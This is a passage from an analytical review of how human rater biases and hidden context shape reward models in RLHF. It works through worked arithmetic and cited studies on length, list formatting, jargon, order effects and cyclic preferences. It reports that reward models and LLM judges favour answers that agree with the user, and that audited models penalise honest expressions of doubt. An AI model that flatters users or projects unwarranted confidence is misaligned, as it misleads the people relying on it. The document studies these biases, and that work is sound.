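The researchers' own examples isolate some features well and others badly. In the list example, both versions give the same three benefits of exercise (better heart health, stronger bones and improved mood), but one numbers them. In the length example, the short version says that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long version also suggests jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day and mentions the stress hormone cortisol, so a rater who prefers it may be responding to its length, its technical vocabulary or its practical advice.

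Comparing two answers that differ only in formatting can't show that a preference is wrong. If raters choose the numbered list, the numbering caused the choice, but it may have done so by making the answer easier to use. The comparison also doesn't show how raters would choose if the content differed. To learn whether formatting can outweigh accuracy, an experimenter has to make raters choose between them, for example by using a numbered list only for the answer with a factual error.

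### What raters look at

Raters might judge by headings and length because they don't read everything. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 24 people as they read pairs of short answers, averaging 58 words, and chose between them. People did not look directly at about half the words. Some of this is normal, since readers skip short and predictable words in any text.

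The preferred answers were longer, and people spent slightly less time per word on them than on the rejected answers. People may simply read longer answers faster, so this difference doesn't establish that good answers are easier to read. The labels "preferred" and "rejected" also came from the dataset's original raters, not from the people whose eyes the researchers tracked.

Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, used webcams and mouse tracking to observe 59 online workers as they questioned language models about topics of their choice. On average, people gave the most attention to the early part of an answer, and they spent a larger share of their time there when the answer was long. They tended to prefer the answer they had read further into, and reading behaviour predicted their choices with 64% accuracy, against about 55% for models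 given only the text. People probably read further because they liked the answer, though someone who stops early may also miss what would have changed their mind.

If raters concentrate on the opening of a long answer, they might use its visible structure to guess what the rest contains. Neither study tested this. Chang and colleagues came close to a formatting experiment by randomly adding an instruction to reply in bullet points to the prompts. Knowing which prompts included it did not help their statistical model predict which answer people preferred. This is only weak evidence against an effect of bullet points, because there were 695 side-by-side comparisons, the answers also differed in content, and the variable did not record how many bullet points each answer had.

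### The missing experiment

No study appears to have varied the number of steps or sections while holding content and word count fixed. Zilinskas and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that separating the two explanations of their results would require an experiment that varies presentation and keeps content the same. The list pairs by Bharadwaj and colleagues come closest, and people usually preferred the version with the list. But those pairs compare a list with prose rather than a long list with a short one, and the raters said which version they preferred, not which seemed more thorough.

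In *LLM or Human?* (2026), 45% of participants preferred research abstracts that a language model had edited, against 27–28% each for human-written abstracts and fully model-generated ones. An edited abstract keeps much of the original's substance, so presentation probably contributed to the preference. But the result doesn't isolate the effect of presentation, because editing can also make a text clearer, and the preference came mainly from participants who had information about who wrote what.

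The missing experiment would not be difficult. Each answer could appear, in the same words, as two paragraphs, four numbered items or eight numbered items. Some raters would estimate how many separate points the answer makes, and others would say which version is better. Line breaks make a list taller on the screen than a paragraph with the same number of words, so raters who thought the list covered more might be responding to its height rather than its number of parts. Extra line spacing in the paragraphs could make the versions equally tall.

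Whether raters see one answer or two may also matter. In Jansen-Osmann and Wiedenbauer's experiments, turns affected people's distance judgments when they had explored two routes, but not when they had explored only one. If steps in an answer work the same way, dividing an answer into steps should have little effect on raters who score it alone, but should distort their ratings when they compare two answers side by side. Developers collect most of their ratings through such comparisons.

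## Which rating distortions can a reward model learn at all?

A reward model takes a prompt and one answer and returns one number. It can learn that raters like numbered steps, because the steps are part of the answer, but it can't learn to favour whichever answer came first, because its input doesn't include the order. For most of the distortions described so far, simple arithmetic shows whether a reward model could learn them, even where nobody has measured how strongly raters have them. The calculations below assume unlimited ratings and a reward model that can give any answer any score, so any limits come from giving each answer a single score, not from a shortage of data.

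### A feature of the answer

Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 0.5 in log odds, but B has a feature, such as extra length, that raters overvalue by 0.8. The log odds of choosing A are then 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so raters choose B 57% of the time and the reward model scores B 0.3 higher.

A per-response bias like this one doesn't show up in the data as a problem. If each answer's score is its quality plus whatever raters add for its features, the scores reproduce the raters' choices exactly. The reward model will also predict well when a developer tests it on new comparisons by the same raters.

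*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the Bradley-Terry formula by assuming that the difference between a rater's biases towards two answers varies randomly around zero. This assumption fails when most raters are biased towards longer answers.

To correct this, a developer would need to split each score into quality and a bonus for length. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that comparisons alone cannot determine the split. In the example, B might have a quality of 0 and a bonus of 0.8, or a quality of 0.8 and no bonus, and the predicted choices would be identical. Xu and colleagues checked this on 48 sets of comparisons by LLM judges, though the algebra is the same for people. Neither changing the assumed size of the bonus nor collecting 26 times as many comparisons affected how well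 the formula fitted.

LMSYS could estimate a coefficient for length on Chatbot Arena because it gave each AI model a single strength across thousands of answers of different lengths. A reward model scores each answer separately, so length no longer varies while the score stays fixed, and the coefficient can't be estimated this way.

Raters may also differ in how much they overvalue a feature. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, prove that a bias shared by all raters can become part of the reward, but that differences between raters cannot, because the trained model never receives the rater's identity. Suppose length is truly worth 0, but one rater overvalues it by 1.3 and another by 0.3. If the developer records who made each choice and the two raters judged some of the same pairs, the developer can learn that their biases differ by 1.0, but not how large either one is. Biases of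 0.5 and −0.5, with length truly worth 0.8, would predict the same choices.

### The order of the answers

Now suppose A is better than B by 1 in log odds, and whichever answer the rater sees first gains 1. When A comes first, its log odds are 2 and raters choose it 88% of the time. When B comes first, the two effects cancel and raters choose A 50% of the time. If the developer randomises the order, raters choose A 69% of the time, and the reward model learns a difference of about 0.80 instead of the true 1.

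When the order is randomised, an order effect shrinks A's recovered score advantage over B but never reverses it, however strong the effect is. Each answer benefits from coming first equally often, and A does better when it comes first than B does when it comes first. An order effect of 3 would shrink the advantage to 0.20.

Small differences shrink proportionally more than large ones, so the shrunken differences don't quite add up. If A is better than B by 1 and B is better than C by 1, the reward model should recover a difference of 0.80 for each of those pairs and 1.67 for A against C, but the two smaller differences add up to only 1.60. No single set of scores fits these choices exactly. However, A would beat C 84% of the time when the other two pairs imply 83%, and a developer would struggle to detect that discrepancy.

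Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order. If so, a randomised order effect does little harm beyond making ratings less informative. This is true when a developer generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. In RLHF, the size of the gaps between scores also matters, because it affects how far training shifts the language model towards the better answer. Shrinking every gap by a fifth has the same effect as making the penalty for moving away from the starting model 25% stronger.

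The result is worse when the order isn't random. Suppose a company always shows its new model's answer first, and that answer is worse by 0.5. The order effect of 1 turns this into an advantage of 0.5. The reward model receives the text but not the order, so it can learn the order effect as a per-response bias, giving higher scores to the new model's style. Partial randomisation doesn't prevent this. If the new model's answer comes first 80% of the time and is worse by 0.3, raters still choose it 58% of the time, and the reward model scores it 0.31 higher than the other answer.

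As Xu and colleagues point out, a developer who records the order and varies it for the same pair can work out the size of the order effect from the comparisons. In the original example, A's log odds are 2 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second. Their average, 1, is the difference in quality, and half the gap between them, also 1, is the order effect.

A system that receives both answers together can learn an order effect directly. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) tests for this in systems that compare two images, by swapping the images and checking whether accuracy changes. The rest of this section concerns ordinary reward models, which score one answer at a time.

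### Other influences missing from the data

Order is an example of hidden context, which Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) define in *Distributional Preference Learning* as anything that affects a rater's choice but is not part of the reward model's input. Other examples are the rater's identity, mood and previous judgements. The paper proves that Bradley–Terry training averages over hidden context. If every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared, the scores rank answers by Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives.

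Averaging over a randomised order preserves the ranking, because a better answer has a higher win rate against every opponent, but averaging over influences that change which answer people prefer may not. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college and asks them whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, US aid for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of value from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10 units (the values are invented). The information is worth 1.2 units on average, but if all users choose what suits them, it wins only 20% of comparisons and the reward model gives it a low score.

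A reference point that the reward model never receives, such as an excellent answer that the rater saw a minute earlier, is hidden context too. If such reference points vary at random between ratings, the reward model learns an average over them. If they correlate with particular kinds of answer, it can learn a bias towards or against those answers, as it can when answers are shown in a non-random order.

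### Fixed and moving reference points

The logarithmic curve used earlier for the imagined coasts, f(x) = ln(1 + x), shows when scores can represent a reference point. Suppose three answers contain 0, 1 and 2 useful examples, and raters prefer more examples. Suppose also that the gap they judge between two answers sets the log odds of choosing the better one. If raters always count up from 0, the gap is ln 2 − ln 1 = 0.69 between the answers with 0 and 1 examples, and ln 3 − ln 2 = 0.41 between those with 1 and 2.

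Now suppose the screen shows a model answer with two examples, but only when raters compare the answer with one example to the answer with two. Raters then judge each answer in this pair by how far it falls short of two examples. The shortfalls are 1 and 0, so the gap is 0.69 instead of 0.41.

| Comparison | Always judged from 0 | Answers with 1 and 2 judged from 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 example against 0 | 0.69 (odds of 2 to 1) | 0.69 (2 to 1) |
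| 2 examples against 1 | 0.41 (3 to 2) | 0.69 (2 to 1) |
| Sum of the two steps | 1.10 (3 to 1) | 1.39 (4 to 1) |
| 2 examples against 0, as raters judge it | 1.10 (3 to 1) | 1.10 (3 to 1) |

When the reference point stays at 0, the steps add up, so one set of scores (0, 0.69 and 1.10) reproduces every choice. The reward model learns the raters' warped scale, in which a second example is worth less than the first. When the reference point moves, the two steps imply odds of 4 to 1 but raters give odds of 3 to 1, so no set of scores can fit all three pairs.

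Training produces scores anyway. If each pair is equally common, both fitted steps are about 0.60. These scores predict win rates of 65%, 65% and 77%, while the actual rates are 67%, 67% and 75%. The scores preserve the ranking, and the error is so small that detecting it would take a large number of ratings.

To represent a moving reference point exactly, a model has to let an answer's value depend on the answers shown beside it. *DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a choice model that does this by adding to each option's standalone value a term for each other option on offer and further terms for combinations of options. The model can represent the decoy effect, for example, in which a clearly inferior option makes the option that beats it more attractive. Such a model can fit comparisons that no fixed set of scores can fit, but it doesn't give each answer a single score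 that holds in every setting, which standard RLHF needs.

The contradiction in the table would rarely show up in a real dataset. Sun and colleagues note that developers usually compare each answer with only one other. With two answers to a prompt, single scores can fit any win rate. The conflict arises when the reward model applies what it has learned to similar answers to other prompts. A second example will appear to be worth 0.41 on some prompts and 0.69 on others, and the model will learn a value in between.

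### A reference point in the prompt

The user's opinion can be a reference point that changes from prompt to prompt, but a reward model can still learn it because the opinion is part of the prompt. Shapira and colleagues define agreement as a property of the prompt and answer together. Their definition covers opinions that the user only implies or that emerge over several messages.

Suppose the possible answers to a political question lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a scale, and raters prefer answers closer to the user's opinion. If the user is at 0, scores of 0, −0.69 and −1.10 for the three answers reproduce the raters' choices. If the user is at 2, the same scores work in reverse order. The two sets of scores don't conflict, because raters normally compare answers to the same prompt. A reward model can therefore learn to favour agreement with the user, whatever the user thinks.

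The rater's own opinion is normally hidden context. Suppose the prompt contains no opinion, and half the raters are at 0 and the other half at 2. When they compare the answers at 0 and 1, raters at 0 choose the answer at 0 two thirds of the time and raters at 2 choose it 40% of the time, so it wins 53% of comparisons overall. The answer at 2 beats the answer at 1 equally often, so the reward model scores both extreme answers 0.13 above the middle one. No rater prefers both extreme answers to the middle one, since all of them rank the middle answer second.

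*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes Borda count as favouring compromise answers that no group strongly objects to. In this example it does the opposite, because the logarithmic curve makes raters more decisive about answers near their own view. The shape of a reference-point effect in individual raters can therefore change which answer a reward model ranks highest, even when the model has no information about the reference point.

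### When attention varies

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, covers all these cases with one formula:

log odds of choosing A = default + attention × true difference

The true difference is how much better A would seem to a rater who had considered everything relevant. Attention is a non-negative multiplier that sets how much of that difference affects the choice. The default is everything that pushes raters towards one answer regardless of quality, such as order, format or salience. Xing motivates the formula with rational inattention, an economic theory in which people limit how much they find out because finding out takes effort, but does not claim to derive it for ratings in general.

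The formula separates two reasons why raters might split almost evenly. If the true difference is 0.2 and attention is 1, raters choose the better answer 55% of the time because the answers are close. If the true difference is 2 and attention is 0.1, they also choose it 55% of the time, but because they mostly miss a large difference, such as a subtle error in a fluent answer. The Bradley–Terry model treats the answers as close in both cases.

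Xing proves that single scores can fit a set of comparisons if and only if the log odds add up to zero around every loop, which is called the cycle condition. If scores exist, going from A to B to C and back to A adds and subtracts each score once, which leaves zero. Conversely, if every loop adds up to zero, all chains of comparisons between two answers give the same total, so one can set any answer's score to 0 and find the others by adding log odds along a chain. The moving reference point fails this test because its log odds add up to about 0.29 around the loop (0.69 + 0.69 − 1.10).

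If attention is the same for every pair and there is no default, the comparisons pass, because attention only stretches or shrinks the whole scale. They also pass if the default comes from each answer's own features, which is the per-response bias described at the start of this section. If attention differs between pairs, the comparisons usually fail.

Xing gives an example in which most raters prefer the better answer in every pair, but the reward model still gets the ranking wrong. Answers A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0, and there is no default. The figures below set the free scale factor to 0.1 and assume that raters compare all three pairs equally often.

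| Pair | True difference | Attention | Log odds | Difference in fitted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.07 |
| A against C | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.27 |
| B against C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

The fitted scores are about 0.27 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C. B scores highest because raters can easily see that it is better than C. A's advantage over C is twice as large, but the reasons for it are hard to notice, so A scores lower than B. Counting majorities would have put A first.

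The error also depends on which pairs the developer collects. If raters compare A with B twice as often as each of the other pairs, the fitted scores of A and B are equal. If they compare A with B more often than that, A ranks first. A developer can therefore change which answer the reward model scores highest by changing only the mix of pairs, even if the raters' preferences stay the same.

### How cyclic are real votes?

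Any set of log odds splits into a part that single scores can reproduce and a leftover, called the cyclic component, that runs around loops. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang and colleagues, 2008) introduced this split to the study of rankings. In the table above, the leftover is about 0.17 in favour of A over B, B over C and C over A. It makes up 31% of the sum of squared log odds there, but only 1.3% in the example with the moving reference point.

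Xing looked for a cyclic component in 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, treating each AI model as one item. Removing ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. The cyclic component made up 4.2% of the log odds.

Chance alone produces some cycles, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from the best-fitting single scores. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% across the simulations, and only 0.8% of them reached the observed share (p = 0.008). Single scores therefore don't fully explain these votes, but the misfit is small. Xing estimates that using single scores loses 0.0034 bits of information per vote, or roughly 0.0013 after allowing for noise, while one vote can carry up to 1 bit.

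The result also depends on how ties are counted. When Xing counted each tie as half a win for both models, the evidence weakened to p = 0.06, and it disappeared when pairs with few votes were also included. No single loop of three models was distinguishable from chance. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) does list a loop in an early Arena dataset, among RWKV-4-Raven-14B, ChatGLM-6B and GPT4All-13B-snoozy. That loop didn't affect first place, because GPT-4 beat every other model studied.

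Cycles in Arena votes could come from differences between subjects rather than from attention. Suppose people ask about coding, history and poetry equally often. On coding, voters rank the models A, B, C from best to worst. On history the order is B, C, A, and on poetry it is C, A, B. Over all the votes, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A reward model could learn these preferences, because it receives the prompt and can score answers differently in each subject. Xing acknowledges that pooling votes over prompts and voters could explain the cyclic component. The Arena result therefore doesn't show that raters' choices among answers to a single prompt are cyclic.

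*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found that in 1.8 million Arena votes, results between closely related models were more lopsided than the models' scores predicted. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. Across versions of the same model, the log odds were 1.37 times as large as the scores predicted. This pattern fits poorly with low attention as the cause, because low attention should make results between models that are hard to tell apart less lopsided than predicted.

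Bakshi and colleagues explain this with an old finding about choice. When two options are nearly identical, people compare them on the few details that differ, so the better one wins more reliably. When the options are very different, much depends on taste. Voters also declared ties more often between versions of the same model (44% of votes) than between unrelated models (35%), so with versions of the same model they either saw no difference or agreed more on which was better. The wording and formatting of the answers predicted the effect better than their meaning did.

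In Xing's formula, this would mean that the multiplier is larger for similar answers, whatever the reason. This could matter for reward models because developers often have raters compare two answers from the same language model, which tend to be more alike than answers from different models. If developers combine these ratings with comparisons between different models, the multiplier would vary within the dataset. Bakshi and colleagues present this only as a hypothesis, since they studied scores for models, not individual answers. They also found that correcting for the effect barely changed the order of the leaderboard.

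### What choices alone cannot show

Xing proves that a more flexible model is not enough by itself in cases where scores are the wrong format, because choices don't determine the three parts of the formula. Suppose raters choose A over B 60% of the time, which is a log odds of about 0.4. All of these explanations fit that rate.

| Default | Attention | True difference | Which answer is better? |
|---|---|---|---|
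| 0 | 1 | 0.4 | A, slightly |
| 0 | 0.1 | 4 | A, by far |
| 0.9 | 1 | −0.5 | B |
| 0.4 | 0 | any | unknown |

Collecting more pairs doesn't solve the problem. For any true values and levels of attention, some set of defaults makes the formula fit the data perfectly. If we can rule out defaults, every majority favours the better answer, because attention can't be negative, but the size of that answer's advantage remains unknown. Randomising the order of the answers removes, on average, the defaults that come from order, but not those that come from an answer's length or format.

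Low attention also makes each rating less informative. Xing derives the minimum number of ratings needed to tell which of two answers is better. For a true difference of 0.5 in either direction and an error rate of at most 5%, the minimum is 14 ratings if attention is 1 and about 1,300 if attention is 0.1. The minimum grows with the inverse square of attention, so a tenth of the attention requires about a hundred times as many ratings.

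Other measurements can distinguish effects that choices alone cannot. Xing reanalysed an experiment by Tavares and colleagues in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true difference for every choice, whereas the true difference between AI answers is almost never known.

Participants differed greatly in how strongly the true difference affected their choices. The fitted multipliers imply that, for a one-step difference, the least sensitive participant would choose correctly about 61% of the time and the most sensitive about 94%. If raters' sensitivity varies this much and different raters judge different pairs, the pooled data will reflect the uneven attention that produces cycles.

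Response times showed how large the difference was. People took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer. The response time carried 0.035 bits about how much closer, which is little for one choice but adds up over many.

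People also tended to choose the bar they looked at longer. With the true difference held constant, looking at one bar for a second longer than the other went with an increase of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, compared with 1.14 for a whole step of true difference. This looks like a default that comes from salience, but people may also look longer at a bar because they are about to choose it, and the data fit both explanations. Judging angles is also much simpler than judging chatbot answers, where a slow rater may simply be reading a long text.

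### Can assumptions fill the gap?

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a more general version of this problem. It describes a person as a reward function (what the person wants) and a planner (how the person turns wants into actions, including every bias). Even someone who could predict a person's behaviour perfectly could not work out which combination of the two had produced it.

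A rater who always chooses the longer answer may want length and choose well, want brevity and always choose the opposite of what they want, or want nothing in particular and choose the longer answer out of habit. All three explanations predict the same choices in every comparison, so further comparisons can't rule any of them out. In principle, this ambiguity can lead to serious mistakes. Whatever an AI system does to satisfy the rater, its mistake is at least half as bad as the worst possible one under some reward function that fits these choices.

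Scientists usually choose between rival explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help here, because reversing both the wants and the planner gives an explanation of almost the same complexity. They also argue that some absurd explanations, such as the one in which the person wants nothing, are simpler than the true one. The reversal result doesn't depend on this second argument, which is weaker and which they call a conjecture. Human psychology is complicated, but it could still be the simplest way to generate human behaviour.

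They use anchoring to show how much detail a realistic account would need. In an experiment by Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. To correct for anchoring, one would have to know how strong it is for each person and product, and it seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Armstrong and Mindermann still expect that a few assumptions about what people want and how they choose, together with enough data, could determine the rest. These assumptions have to come from outside the data. People evidently share some of them, since they often agree about when someone else is acting irrationally.

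*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) assumes in advance that people may have false beliefs and may give too much weight to the near future. This lets its method infer people's preferences, beliefs and biases together from their actions, although a few actions often fit more than one explanation. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) applies a similar idea to comparisons. It assumes a rule for how raters choose, then estimates rewards and each rater's reliability together. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) assumes less. Armstrong and Mindermann describe its approach as starting with a model of a nearly rational person and adjusting it to fit someone who makes systematic errors.

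Modest assumptions would be enough to measure some of the distortions in ratings. If we assume that an answer is equally good wherever it appears on the screen, varying the order reveals the order effect. If we assume that the two versions in a counterfactual pair are equally good, raters' choices between them reveal their bias towards the feature that differs. For example, if raters choose the longer version 69% of the time, they overvalue length by 0.8 in log-odds. Xu and colleagues tested this second method on an LLM judge. Once the data included the same content in short and long versions, one value for the bias clearly fitted the comparisons best. Before that, every value had fitted equally well.

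The assumption about order is hard to dispute, but with length someone still has to judge whether the extra words add anything.

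## Do trained reward models show the raters' biases?

Counterfactual pairs can reveal biases in reward models as well as in raters. An experimenter has the model score both versions in each pair. The skew is the share of pairs in which the version with more of the tested feature scores higher. Bharadwaj and colleagues used the same pairs to test people and reward models for bias toward length, list formatting, technical wording, agreement with the user and vagueness.

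### The same pairs for people and reward models

Each feature had 100 pairs. The questions for length, formatting and technical wording came from Chatbot Arena. For agreement, the researchers generated questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. For vagueness, they mostly used researchers' questions about language technology. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers used the majority judgment. Crowd workers judged every feature except vagueness, which three of the paper's authors judged because it needed specialist knowledge. Four reward models, two built on Gemma and two on Llama, scored the same pairs.

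| Feature | Skew among people | Average skew of the reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Technical wording | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| List formatting | about the same as the models | 89.5% |
| Agreement with the user | about 50% | slightly lower |
| Vagueness | much lower than the models | about 61% |

People usually chose the shorter version, while the reward models usually scored the longer one higher. People clearly disliked technical wording, but the reward models showed almost no preference for or against it. The models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the technical pairs. If the two sets of choices were unrelated but had the same skews, they would disagree on 49% of pairs, so the scores didn't help predict which answer people would choose in the technical pairs.

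People and reward models favoured the agreeable version about equally often, but they chose differently on 41% of those pairs. Three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the agreeable version much more often than either, roughly 75 to 85% of the time.

The human figures are less reliable than they look. After the researchers excluded ties and three-way splits, 89 length pairs remained, so the 33.7% rate at which majorities chose the longer version has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The paper's agreement rate for those pairs implies that all three raters agreed on only about 16% of them. Three raters choosing between the versions at random would all agree 25% of the time, or less often if some called a tie. Majority voting also exaggerates individual raters' preferences. If every rater had the same chance of choosing the longer version in every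 pair, a majority rate of 33.7% would correspond to about 39% for a single rater.

A reward model's skew measures how consistently the model favors one version over the other, not how strongly. A model that scored every longer version 0.01 higher would have a skew of 100%, even though the Bradley–Terry formula predicts from that gap that raters would choose the longer version barely more than half the time. So these skews can't be converted into log odds and compared directly with the strength of a rater's bias.

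Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the amount of each feature with the choices. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people. The paper describes the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' choices, but the difference in sign matters more than the ratio, because people on average leaned slightly against features that the models favoured. The correlation of −0.12 accounts for only about 1% of the variation in people's choices, and it combines lists, which people liked, with features they disliked.

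### Whose choices did the models learn?

If reward models learn from people, it is puzzling that they favour things people dislike. Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for an answer in the Skywork collection, a public set of comparisons on which developers had trained all four models. In a sample of 2,500 of these comparisons, lists won 65.5% of the time and jargon 54.4%.

This suggests an explanation for the technical wording result. Ordinary technical answers often contain more detail than plain ones, a difference the counterfactual pairs were meant to remove. Suppose jargon lowers an answer's log odds of being preferred by 0.9, but the detail that usually comes with it raises them by 1.1 (invented figures). The technical answer will then win 55% of ordinary comparisons. A reward model that treats jargon as a sign of detail can score an answer with jargon higher even when the detail is missing.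 Such a model has learned a correlation in the data but not the raters' dislike of the wording itself.

The same explanation doesn't work for every feature. People liked lists even more in isolation than the training labels would suggest, so lists pose no puzzle. For length, agreement and vagueness, Bharadwaj and colleagues found largely the same correlation in the training labels as among people who judged isolated pairs. Those people preferred shorter answers, so the labels apparently did little to teach the models to prefer longer ones.

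The paper also describes the training labels as human choices, but most were not. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) lists the source of each label in the collection's first version.

| Source of the label | Comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, an earlier reward model | 59,539 | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 8,504 | 10% |
| People's ratings of answers | 7,221 | 9% |
| Safety data, paired by a rule | 6,709 | 8% |

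Liu and colleagues list the safety data as human-labelled, but a fixed rule chose a refusal as the winning answer if the prompt was harmful and a helpful reply if it was harmless. They then kept only the pairs that an earlier version of their reward model ranked correctly. Even the 7,221 comparisons in the third row are indirect, because people rated answers on qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity, and the developers then paired answers with different helpfulness ratings. The four reward models learned from a second version of the dataset. The developers had removed about 5,000 comparisons from its ArmoRM part, so the share based on people's ratings was still only about 9%.

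A random sample of 2,500 comparisons would contain about 235 that rest on people's ratings. The 65.5% for lists therefore mostly reflects ArmoRM's preferences. ArmoRM may have learned them from earlier human ratings, but neither paper checks this. Half of the comparisons ArmoRM labelled are about mathematics, where numbered steps may accompany better working.

Two of the four reward models belong to a family called GRM, whose developers, according to Christian and colleagues, also used a separate mixture of 632,000 preference comparisons. None of the four learned from the crowd workers who judged the counterfactual pairs. The diagnosis clearly shows that these models differ from people, but it can't show what happened to any particular raters' biases during training.

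### What happens when the labels are random?

Wu, who also ran the experiment in which people failed to notice that their choices had been swapped, tested how wrong labels affect reward models. Wu took 160,800 comparisons from HH-RLHF, reversed the recorded choice in 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50% of them at random, and trained reward models of 86 million and 2 billion parameters several times on each version. Reversing half of the choices at random leaves no information in the labels about what the raters preferred.

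With the original labels, the correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.16. It rose to 0.22 with 10% or 20% of the labels reversed and to 0.29 with 30% reversed. The raters' preference for length can't explain the rise, because reversing labels dilutes every preference in the data. If raters chose the longer answer 55% of the time, reversing 30% of the labels would reduce that to 52%. The models could probably learn less about quality from the reversed labels, so length accounted for more of the remaining differences between scores.

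Wu's overall increase from 0.16 to 0.39 compares two different statistics. The 0.16 is a Pearson correlation, which depends on the size of the scores. The 0.39, for the version with half of the labels reversed, is a Spearman correlation, which uses only their order. The Pearson correlation for that version was 0.15, because the scores had shrunk towards zero. The safer comparison is therefore the rise from 0.16 to 0.29. A rank correlation of 0.39 is also too weak to support Wu's claim that a model trained on pure noise orders its scores by length.

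Both correlations pool answers to thousands of different prompts. Some of the link between length and score could come from differences between prompts, if those that call for long answers also get higher scores. Such differences wouldn't affect the choice between two answers to the same prompt.

Even so, this experiment comes close to the retraining needed to tell an inherited bias from one with another source. Random labels don't favour longer outputs, but training on them produced a length bias. Because random labels also contain no information about quality, the result can't show how much of the length bias in a well-trained reward model has the same origin.

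A developer who checks only accuracy might not notice the damage. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy on new comparisons by only 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5. But the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers, which matters for RLHF, had halved by the time Wu reversed about 16% of the labels.

### Preferences from the base model

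The bias towards length in Wu's models must have come from something other than the labels, and the base model is an obvious candidate. The reward model's new final layer can easily use whatever the base model already represents prominently.

Christian and colleagues trained Gemma and Llama reward models identically and found that they differed. They found the same difference in ten leading public reward models, using the same single-word test with 54 questions about the best or worst thing ever. Among the ten highest-scoring replies to the positive questions, the Gemma-based models averaged 5 words about love and relationships and none about individual achievement. The Llama-based models averaged 3.7 about love and relationships and 2.3 about individual achievement. One developer had trained a Gemma and a Llama reward model on the same ratings. Variations of "Love" scored highest in one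 and variations of "Freedom" in the other.

To trace the difference to its source, the researchers treated the gap between two base models as if it were a reward:

implicit reward of a word = log(probability in Llama / probability in Gemma)

A word that Llama is twice as likely to produce gets about 0.69, and one that Gemma is twice as likely to produce gets about −0.69. This value is the reward that RLHF would need to turn Gemma into Llama, up to a scale factor and a constant for each prompt. The researchers weighted each value by the word's average probability in the two models, because rare words that neither model is likely to produce could otherwise dominate the results. "Freedom" ranked highest and "Love" second lowest.

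The marker for bold text had the lowest value of all. Before any training on the ratings in question, Gemma was much more likely than Llama to begin its reply in bold. Christian and colleagues did not test whether Gemma-based reward models also score bold answers higher. If they do, that formatting bias would have a source other than the raters. Bold text was also the kind of formatting most strongly linked with winning votes on Compar:IA.

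Some of these experiments used the Skywork collection, as did the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues studied. The gap between the Gemma and Llama versions narrowed early in training, then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. About 100,000 comparisons from another dataset mostly removed the gap, but they were not enough in an exploratory test with a third base model, Qwen. The effect may also grow with scale. The difference between "Freedom" and "Love" generally increased with model size, though the researchers measured this in base models, not reward models.

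### An audit of newer reward models

Reward models have improved since Bharadwaj and colleagues' study. In *One Bias After Another*, an audit from March 2026, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five: three from the second Skywork series, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and a 2023 model built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

The test for length bias used school mathematics problems, each with an incorrect answer (184 words on average), a correct answer (171 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). The older model ranked the correct answer above the incorrect one far more often when the correct answer was padded, while several newer models did so less often.

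Fein and colleagues call this an overcorrection, because the newer models' developers had selected training data to remove the preference for verbosity. A human reader might well prefer 171 words to 477, but not if the shorter answer is wrong. The overcorrection doesn't extend to every kind of answer. Across the varied answers in RewardBench 2, scores from one of the newer Skywork models still correlated with length at 0.27, compared with 0.61 for the older model. Longer answers in that collection may be better, so the model could still penalize padding despite the positive correlation.

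All five models penalised expressions of doubt. When the researchers began a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. The models also scored incorrect answers higher when they were stated directly, although doubt is more appropriate when the answer is wrong. The audit doesn't show whether the penalty came from human raters, because people weren't asked to judge these pairs and the evidence that raters reward confidence is mixed.

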